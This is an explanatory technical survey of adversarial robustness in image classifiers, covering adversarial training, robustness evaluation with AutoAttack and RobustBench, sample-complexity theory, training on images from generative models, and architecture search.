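# Generated training data and architecture search for adversarially robust image classifiers

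## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the three techniques

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the effect since about 2013 and have found it in many kinds of networks and applications.

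The most widely used remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer alters the training images to make the network fail and trains it on the altered images. This helps a good deal, but it leaves many images open to attack and needs more data and computing than ordinary training. Researchers have tried to improve on it in three ways. One is to enlarge the training set with images from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling those in its own training set. Another is architecture search, in which a program picks the network's layers and connections. The third is to use reinforcement learning to train a controller, a model that chooses the network's design, the training data or the attack settings.

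### How a small change moves the answer

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives the classifier 3,072 inputs, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and that a total above zero means "cat". The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

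Changing one input moves the score by only about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative weight. All 3,072 changes then lower the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The score of a cat image that started at 0.5 falls to −0.46.

If the sign of each change is chosen at random instead, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, and the image is still classified as a cat. The attacker's changes are just as faint but move the score 55 times as far, which is why a classifier can cope with camera noise and still fail against an attacker. With weights of a fixed size, the gap widens as images grow, because the attacker's effect increases in proportion to the number of inputs and the random effect only with its square root.

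A deep network is nonlinear, but over very short distances it often behaves almost linearly, with the gradient of its loss taking the place of the weights. The loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label, and the gradient gives, for each input, how fast the loss would rise if that input increased. The linear argument explains the size of the effect, but not why trained networks are so sensitive in directions that mean nothing to people. One possible explanation, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

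The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each colour value, usually to 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), often to 128/255, or about 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget, but an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels and alter their values by more than 8/255.

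Both budgets are laboratory conventions. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used optimisation. Robustness also transfers poorly from one kind of change to another. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* that adversarially trained networks tend to do badly against threats they did not meet in training.

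### Adversarial training

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, start from a formulation by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The ideal is to find network weights θ that make errors as rare as possible when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image x with label y:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta;\theta)\neq y\big]\Big]$$

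Here D is the distribution that images come from, f is the network, and the bracketed term equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Nobody can optimise this directly, since D is unknown and a count of errors has no useful gradient. In practice developers average over the training set and put the cross-entropy loss in place of the count:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

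Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. One training step with common CIFAR-10 settings goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of training images, say 128, with their labels.
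2. It adds a random offset between −8/255 and 8/255 to every colour value.
3. It runs the images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, leaving the weights alone.
4. It moves each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original or has left the valid range.
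5. It repeats the previous two operations until it has taken ten such steps.
6. It computes the loss on the finished images, with the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

On the 0–255 scale of an image file, a colour value of 120 may therefore end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random offset takes it to 123 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then stops at 128.

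Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds the perturbation in several steps, recomputing the gradient at each one. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it uses the whole perturbation budget in one step, adding ε times the sign of the gradient. FGSM finds the exact worst case in the linear example, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss it. Training with FGSM alone takes much less computation than training with PGD, but it sometimes produces a network that withstands FGSM and fails almost completely under PGD.

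With ten attack steps per weight update, adversarial training needs eleven forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. It also usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. A network that gets 8,500 of 10,000 test images right, and 5,500 of them right under PGD at 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 85% and a robust accuracy of 55% for that attack. TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training, uses a loss function that lets the developer set the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

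NIST named both drawbacks in March 2025, when it listed adversarial training among three classes of mitigation that had "proven to be resilient". The other two, randomised smoothing and formal verification, are meant to provide a mathematical guarantee for individual images. NIST also said that designing models that resist such attacks and keep their accuracy was an open problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, is a draft of a new edition of the taxonomy. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December, and said it focuses on attacks on agentic systems (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) and ways to mitigate them. Neither the announcement nor the abstract contains a position on adversarial training, so the 2025 wording remains the clearest guide to NIST's view.

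Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, often by several percentage points. Ordinary training shows much less of this. The simple remedy is early stopping, in which the developer measures robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeps the checkpoint that scores highest. Leslie Rice and colleagues, whose work Gowal and colleagues summarise, found that plain adversarial training with early stopping gains about as much as TRADES does. If researchers compare a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one, part of the reported gain may therefore come from early stopping rather than the method.

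Robust overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and results up to 2021 are consistent with that. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Gowal and colleagues could cite was 65.87% with extra real photographs and 57.14% without them. The extra photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners have withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Augmentations (automatic alterations of training images, such as blanking out a patch or blending two pictures) had not closed the gap, because none beyond random flips and crops had brought any benefit in adversarial training.

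### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy measured with an attack such as PGD is an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because the attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. A stronger attack can only lower this estimate, as has happened repeatedly in the field's history.

Many of them concern defences that hide their gradients. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy rises sharply, but the network is as fragile as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can get round it by applying it in the forward pass and computing the gradient in the backward pass as though it were absent. NIST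 calls this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and reports that it broke several defences. Random transformations of the input hide gradients in a similar way, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

Researchers call an attack adaptive when they design it for a particular defence. NIST cites a paper in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences this way, and an earlier one in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Researchers can spot some problems without an adaptive attack. If an attack without access to gradients beats one that uses them, or if accuracy stays well above zero even when the budget is huge, the gradients are probably misleading.

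AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a standard robustness test that runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can weaken it by choosing bad ones. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network assign it another label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so hidden gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

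RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a separate table for each dataset and norm. It also lists clean accuracy, the architecture and whether the developers used extra data. Its maintainers restrict entries to defences that AutoAttack can test fairly, which generally rules out networks with random behaviour, zero gradients or an optimisation loop inside the classifier. They also record a lower figure when someone finds a stronger attack. A RobustBench score is still an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, but it is much harder to inflate than a figure from the developers' own PGD run.

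### Training on generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether a given image is real or generated. Training alternates between them, so that the discriminator gets better at telling real images from generated ones while the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator misclassifies. A trained GAN produces an image in a single pass, so generating a large dataset takes little computation. A common fault is that the generator produces only a narrow range of convincing images.

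Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, training mixes a real image x₀ with random noise z to give x_t = √α_t · x₀ + σ_t · z, where a larger t means more noise. The network learns to predict z from x_t and t by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. This takes many passes through the network, so sampling is slower than with a GAN.

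The usual score for such images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The evaluator passes real and generated images through Inception, an existing classifier, and records its internal features. The next step is to summarise each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and to compute

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

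A lower FID is better, but the score is an incomplete guide to training value because a generator that reproduced its training images would do very well and add nothing to the dataset. Gowal and colleagues argue that useful extra samples should come from the same distribution as the originals without duplicating them.

In their own method, they first train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original 50,000 images. They then draw many new images from the generator and use the ordinary classifier to give each one a pseudo-label. Finally, they run adversarial training on both sets, weighting the loss on original images by α and the loss on generated images by 1 − α. Setting α = 1 gives standard adversarial training. It was not obvious that adding generated images would help, since they all derive from the same 50,000 photographs, and the common view was that generated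 samples were too uniform to train good classifiers.

This method uses the generator only before the classifier is deployed. Other researchers run a generator at test time. Some use it to clean the input. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues use the diffusion model itself as the classifier, choosing the class label under which it predicts the noise best. A generator inside the defence makes robustness harder to test, because attacks must get through a longer and often random computation that can hide gradients. Gowal and colleagues note that adaptive attacks broke the early cleaning methods Defense-GAN and ME-Net. Chen and colleagues cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 71.29% to 44.53%. Their own diffusion classifier reached 75.67% under adaptive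 attacks, though they put those attacks together themselves.

### Architecture search and controllers

An architecture is the plan of a network: which operations it performs, in what order, how wide each layer is and which layers connect. Architecture search automates the choice. The researcher defines a search space, a procedure for proposing candidates from it and a way to score them. Even a single building block with six connections and five possible operations on each allows 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. When the goal is robustness, scoring takes the most compute, because a fair score requires adversarially training each candidate and then attacking it. Most searches therefore take shortcuts, such as training one large network that contains all the candidates and scoring each as a part of it. These shortcuts can rank candidates wrongly, so a search may miss a better design in the space.

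A controller assigns a probability to each option and samples a set of choices. A network is trained with those choices, and its result on held-out images, for instance its robust accuracy, becomes the reward. The controller then raises the probability of choices that led to a higher reward than expected and samples again. When the choices are layers and connections, this is one form of architecture search. The same procedure can also select augmentations or attack settings, such as the number of PGD steps for each batch. AutoAugment originally used a controller of this kind to learn augmentations from data. It improved ordinary classifiers on several datasets, but it is one of the augmentations that had failed to help adversarial training by 2021.

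### Kinds of study

The evidence on these techniques is both theoretical and experimental. Theoretical work can prove that robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning under certain assumptions, for example that the images of each class form a Gaussian cloud. Experiments are needed to measure how many percentage points a real network would gain.

In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as adding generated images, and hold the network, the attack and the length of training fixed. This gives the best evidence that the change caused any gain, at least for that dataset and network. However, the controls are often less strict than they seem. If a method also uses more computing, two things have changed, and a difference of half a point between single training runs may be due to chance.

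Researchers can measure a search space exhaustively only if it is small. They train and attack every design in it, so they find the best, the worst and the spread between them without relying on a search procedure. The results give no direct evidence about designs outside the space, including the large networks at the top of the leaderboard. Scaling studies do cover large networks. They vary the amount of data, network size and computing budget together and fit a curve to the results. The curve is informative within the tested range and increasingly speculative beyond it.

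Testing whether two techniques work better together than either does alone requires four arms: neither technique, each one separately, and both. Suppose generated data adds six points and a better architecture adds two. Together they might add eight, or only six if they remedy the same weakness, and readers can't tell which happened if a study reports only the arm with both techniques. Leaderboards have the same limitation because neighbouring entries commonly differ in data, architecture, loss function and compute at once.

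## Theoretical reasons why more samples or a different network should help

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that reached 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points below its robust accuracy on training images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so its robustness generalised much worse than its ordinary accuracy. They suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, though enough for ordinary learning, were too few for robust learning, and they proved that robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning on a simple kind of artificial data.

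### How many samples robust learning needs

In their Gaussian model, each example is a list x of d numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One class clusters around an unknown vector θ* and the other around −θ*, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every number:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size, and the noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example (x, y) is then enough for ordinary learning. With high probability, the linear classifier with weights y·x has an error of at most 1%.

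Robust learning takes more. Averaging y·x over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% if n is at least a constant times ε²√d, for budgets ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound, with σ equal to a constant times d^(1/4) and θ* drawn at random. If

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

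Extra samples make the classifier more robust by reducing the noise in its weights. Suppose d is 3,072, the number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ is 4.5. With weights from a single example, the score for the correct class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,180, so the classifier mislabels about 0.5% of new examples. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average absolute value is about 3.7 instead of 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 3.7 × 3,072, or about 2,800, and the classifier then mislabels about two examples in five. Averaging ten examples reduces the average absolute weight to about 1.4 and the attacker's effect to about 1,080, so the classifier mislabels almost no examples under attack.

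The lower bound holds for any network because it depends only on how much information the examples give about θ*. An algorithm that has seen n examples can form a best estimate of θ*, whose entries are small when n is small. An attacker can subtract this estimate from every example of one class and add it to every example of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those n examples. The attack stays within the budget as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε, and the log d term arises because even the largest of the d entries must stay within that limit.

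For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and 55 times 50,000 images would be about 2.8 million. This figure is not a forecast, because the theorem gives only a rate of growth with unknown constants, and at this dimension log d is about 8, which leaves a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget also can't be used directly in the model, where ε is relative to class centres with entries of about 1. A value of 8/255 would fall just below d^(−1/4)/4, or 0.034, where a single example is enough for robust learning too. If images resemble the model at all, the extra demand for data still grows with image size. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so √d is seven times as large.

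Real images do not form two round clouds as the model assumes. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the bound might not apply to them if their noise is smaller than in the model or if the algorithm starts with correct prior information about θ*. Other artificial problems are even harder. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis on inputs made of bits, proves that for some simple logical rules the number of samples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip.

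The experiments in the 2018 paper are qualitatively consistent with the theory. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

A second artificial model in the same paper shows why architecture can matter. Each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more samples for robust learning than for ordinary learning. But a network that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and one example is then enough. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and found that replacing the first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of samples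 needed. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as one would expect for photographs with many intermediate values, so whether a design helps depends on the data.

### Whether a generator can add anything

The Gaussian model also makes precise the most obvious objection to generated data, that a generator trained on the same 50,000 images adds no information. The lower bound applies to every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, so fitting a generator to those examples and training on a million samples from it cannot beat the bound. If the generator is a plain Gaussian fitted to ten examples, the average of its million samples will be very close to the average of the ten, which is a noisy estimate of θ*.

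However, a generator also adds its own assumptions about what images are like, and Schmidt and colleagues list such prior information as a possible way around the need for more examples. Suppose that the entries of θ* come in blocks of four neighbouring pixels with equal values. A generator that assumes this would average over each block and halve the noise in its estimate, the same reduction it would get from four times as many examples. A classifier without the assumption could still benefit from it by training on the generator's images. If the assumption is wrong, training on those images will bias the classifier instead. The layers and training objectives of real image generators do contain such assumptions, though nobody can state them as simply as the block rule.

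*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) extends the Gaussian analysis to a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones from a different distribution. The aim is to find how many synthetic samples make the combined estimate point in nearly the right direction. In the proof, that estimate is a multiple of the true class mean plus an error, so the analysis appears to assume that the generator's samples already carry the right information, which is the point in dispute.

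The lower bound concerns the best possible algorithm, and adversarial training may fall well short of it. Generated images could therefore help a network learn more from the original photographs, even if they add no new information in the strict sense.

Gowal and colleagues have some evidence that good generators do more than copy their training images. They took 10,000 images each from a generator, the CIFAR-10 training set and the test set, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour by comparing Inception features. A generator that memorised its training set would have all its neighbours there, and an ideal one would have a third in each group. For a diffusion model, 29.3% of the neighbours were in the training set, 29.2% in the test set and 41.5% among the other generated images. For mixup, which blends pairs of training images, the shares were 90.3%, 3.9% and 5.8%. Gowal and colleagues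 warn that distance between Inception features is an inaccurate measure. Still, the diffusion model's images had their nearest neighbour in the test set about as often as in the training set, which would be unlikely if the model only copied.

### Conditions for generated data to help

Gowal and colleagues also worked out when training on generated images alone would give a classifier as robust as training on the true distribution. They assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other. They then state four conditions:

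- **Accurate labels.** The ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right on every realistic image.
- **Matching distribution.** The generator produces every set of realistic images with the same probability as the true distribution.
- **No conflicting labels.** The generator never produces an image that lies within the budget of a realistic one and that the labelling classifier labels differently.
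- **Full coverage.** The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of the realistic set.

For a network of limited capacity, accurate labels and a matching distribution are sufficient, because they make the two training problems identical. A network of unlimited capacity still needs accurate labels, but full coverage and the absence of conflicting labels can replace the matching distribution. Such a network can fit all the generated images without error under attack, and because those images reach every part of the realistic set, it must also be correct there. This holds even if most of the generated images are unrealistic, which would explain why blurry samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class gave a small gain.

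No real system meets these conditions. They require accurate labels, for example, but the labelling classifier was right on only 95.68% of CIFAR-10 test images. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, however, and Gowal and colleagues found that violating them had a gradual effect. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-70-16 (a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the base number of channels) still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the earlier best of 57.14%.

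One experiment tested coverage by treating a GAN's output as the real distribution. Only 1% of the training images came from the GAN, and the rest were Gaussian samples. When the 1% included all ten classes, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than ResNet-18, a much smaller residual network. This fits the prediction that a large network can make up for a poor generator, though the proof assumes unlimited capacity, which no finite network has.

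### How robustness carries over from generated to real images

Since no generator matches the true distribution exactly, it matters how much robustness survives the mismatch. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, put a limit on the loss. They measure robustness as an average distance:

$$\text{Rob}(h,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,h(x')\neq y}\text{dist}(x',x)\Big]$$

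Here h is the classifier, D is the distribution of real images x with labels y, and dist is a chosen measure of distance between images. The term inf takes the smallest distance from x to any input x′ that h does not label y. An image that h already gets wrong counts as zero. If D̃ is the distribution of generated images, then for every classifier h

$$\big|\text{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\text{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le \text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

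where cwd is the conditional Wasserstein distance:

$$\text{cwd}(D,\tilde D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\Big[\inf_{J\in\mathcal{J}(D|y,\,\tilde D|y)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim J}\,\text{dist}(x,x')\Big]$$

D|y and D̃|y are the distributions of real and generated images of class y. Each J is a way of pairing real images with generated ones that matches both distributions exactly, and 𝒥 is the set of all such pairings. For each class, the formula takes the smallest average distance over all pairings, and then it averages over classes. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If a generated image is 0.05 from the nearest input that h gets wrong and 0.01 from its real partner, then the real image is between 0.04 and 0.06 from the nearest such input.

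Sehwag and colleagues use the bound to express robustness on real images as robustness on the generated training images, minus a penalty for generalising from those images to the generator's whole distribution, minus a penalty of at most cwd for the mismatch between generated and real images. Drawing more samples is an easy way to reduce the generalisation penalty, but only a better generator can be relied on to reduce the mismatch penalty.

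The theorem needs the classes to be equally frequent in both distributions, which is easy to arrange. A more serious limitation is that it concerns the average distance to the nearest error, not robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Suppose every test image is 0.04 from its nearest error under the ℓ∞ norm. Robust accuracy at 8/255, or 0.031, is then 100%. If instead half the images are at 0.08 and the classifier already gets the other half wrong, the average is still 0.04 but robust accuracy is 50%. The bound is also of little use unless cwd is smaller than the distances that matter, which for this budget means pairing real and generated images to within about 0.03 on every colour value.

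This is hard to check because cwd is hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute, ARC, which measures how well a classifier can tell real images from generated ones when an attacker perturbs both, summed over all perturbation budgets. They prove that cwd is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC means that a generator is far from the real distribution, but a small one does not guarantee that it is close. ARC may still rank generators well in practice, but that has to be tested by experiment.

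### Choosing a network by its kernel

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) include the √d result and work showing that a classifier needs more parameters to be robust in the sense that its output changes slowly with its input. This supports using a larger network but does not help to choose between designs of similar size.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a criterion based on the neural tangent kernel. In an extremely wide network, training barely changes the individual weights, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output with respect to those weights. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of these gradients for images x and x′, computed before training. A large value means a training step on one image also shifts the output for the other.

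Their training loss gives weight 1 − β to unmodified images and β to perturbed ones. The bound on the expected robust error is

$$\text{robust error}\ \lesssim\ \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}y}{N}}\right)+\mathcal{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. L is the number of layers, N is the number of training images and y is the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. The tilde on the first 𝒪 hides logarithmic factors. The N × N matrix K̃ combines three kernels:

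$$\tilde K=(1-\beta)^2\hat K_{\rho}+\beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K_{2\rho}+\bar K_{2\rho}^{\top}\big)+\beta^2\hat K_{2\rho}$$

The matrix K̂_ρ compares images after an attack of size ρ, and K̂_2ρ compares them after a second attack. K̄_2ρ compares images attacked once with images attacked twice. The bound for clean error has the same form, but the images in each kernel have been attacked one fewer time. Under pure adversarial training, where β is 1, clean error depends on images attacked once, and robust error depends on images attacked twice.

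The practical advice is to prefer networks whose K̃ has a large smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. When λ_min is near zero, the network's gradients nearly cancel for some weighted combination of training images, so the network has great difficulty fitting certain labels. A researcher can estimate λ_min for thousands of candidate networks without training any of them. The theory covers the choice of activation functions, skip connections and, for convolutional networks, filter size.

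Wu and colleagues compared such scores with the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks in their own dataset. Kernels computed on attacked images correlated with accuracy notably better than the ordinary kernel. To save time, they replaced the smallest eigenvalue with an estimate based on the size of the whole matrix, so the test supports the general approach more than the exact theorem.

The theorem's assumptions are far from normal training. It needs two classes, inputs scaled to length 1, a very small step size and a network wider than a threshold that depends on the data. The kernels use attacks on the untrained network, whereas adversarial training computes new attacks as the weights change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this linear regime cannot fully explain why networks succeed. The eigenvalue rule is weaker than the theorem because it replaces yᵀK̃⁻¹y with its upper bound,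 N/λ_min. The main term then simplifies to L/√λ_min, and N cancels. An upper bound also cannot prove that one network is better than another, because the network with the worse bound may still have the lower error. The kernel score takes little compute and is best used to shortlist candidates for proper training and testing.

### Whether geometry sets a limit

A recent geometric account raises the question of whether better data and designs can ever be enough. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by adjusting random noise until the network's confidence passed 90%, then estimated the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network,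 the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one class have a dimension of about 10 on the same measure.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network assigns to a class has so many dimensions. Such a set fills most of the input space, so every image lies close to every class. In 18 networks of varying robustness, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust networks. They conclude that networks won't be robust until this dimension falls to that of natural images.

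The paper proposes this as a necessary condition. It does not set a limit on how much data or architecture can help, because it has no formula for the lowest dimension possible with a given number of images or network design. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this dimension, yet it was lower in the more robust ones, so existing methods already lower it.

The evidence for the condition itself is mostly correlational. Salvatore and colleagues do derive the effect in a toy model, where the squared distance from a random point to an ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. But changing every colour value by 8/255, the usual limit, gives a squared distance of only about 3, so the toy model alone does not produce adversarial examples within that limit. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation, because if a network becomes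 confident after a tiny change to random noise, the samples remain close to noise, which varies in every direction.

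## Experiments with images from a separately trained generator

Theory does not settle how much a generator can improve robustness when it is trained on the same photographs as the classifier. Most experiments follow a procedure introduced by Gowal and colleagues in 2021, in which the generator is fully trained before the classifier's adversarial training begins. On CIFAR-10, adding a million generated images has raised the robust accuracy of a fixed architecture by six to nine percentage points.

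### Generating, labelling and mixing

Researchers train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They use the classifier to pseudo-label a large set of generated images, often a million, and then train a new network adversarially on the original and generated images together. Before adversarial training, some teams discard the generated images on which the ordinary classifier is least confident.

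The training loss is a weighted sum over the two sources:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here D̃ is the generator's distribution and f_NR is the ordinary, non-robust classifier, whose answer takes the place of the true label y.

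With α = 0.3, a common setting, a batch of 1,024 images contains 307 photographs with their original labels and 717 generated images with their pseudo-labels. The program perturbs all 1,024 with ten PGD steps, averages the loss over the batch and adjusts the network's weights. Averaging gives the photographs a weight of about 0.3 in the loss and the generated images about 0.7, without any explicit weighting.

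An epoch is still 50,000 images, whatever their source. At α = 0.3, it has 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated images, and takes as long as an epoch of originals alone. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each original 120 times instead of 400, and on each of a million generated images 14 times.

In practice most of these experiments replace the cross-entropy loss with TRADES:

$$L_{\text{ce}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

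The KL term measures how much the network's probabilities change when the attacker perturbs the image. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and in both cases gives the rest to the same other class. The cross-entropy is then 0.105 and the KL term 0.226, so with β = 5 the loss is about 1.24. The label appears only in the cross-entropy term, which may help explain why Gowal and colleagues still saw a gain with a labelling classifier that was wrong on a quarter of the test images.

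### Comparing generators

Gowal and colleagues began with a crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the coordinates, drew 100,000 random points from it and converted the points back into images, which were very blurry. A WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million parameters, reached 54.44% robust accuracy without these images and 55.37% when trained on batches of 80% real and 20% generated images.

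That gain of 0.93 points is not large compared with the variation between training runs, which was ±0.39 over ten runs without generated data, and it comes from the best of several proportions tried, 80% real data. But every proportion of real data from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, so the gain is probably not due to chance. With less than 50% real data, the blurry generated images made the results worse.

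They then compared four modern generators, drawing a million images from each. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are GANs. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them from it. DDPM is an early diffusion model. The neighbour column gives the share of generated images whose nearest neighbour was another generated image. For an ideal generator, this share would be a third.

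| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but trails it by 2.56 points, so FID does not predict which generator performs best. The neighbour statistic ranks all five generators correctly, though five are too few to establish a rule. The comparison also reflects differences in image selection. For BigGAN and VDVAE, Gowal and colleagues sampled five million images and kept those on which a classifier was most confident, but they did not do this for DDPM. This selection improved VDVAE's FID but worsened BigGAN's.

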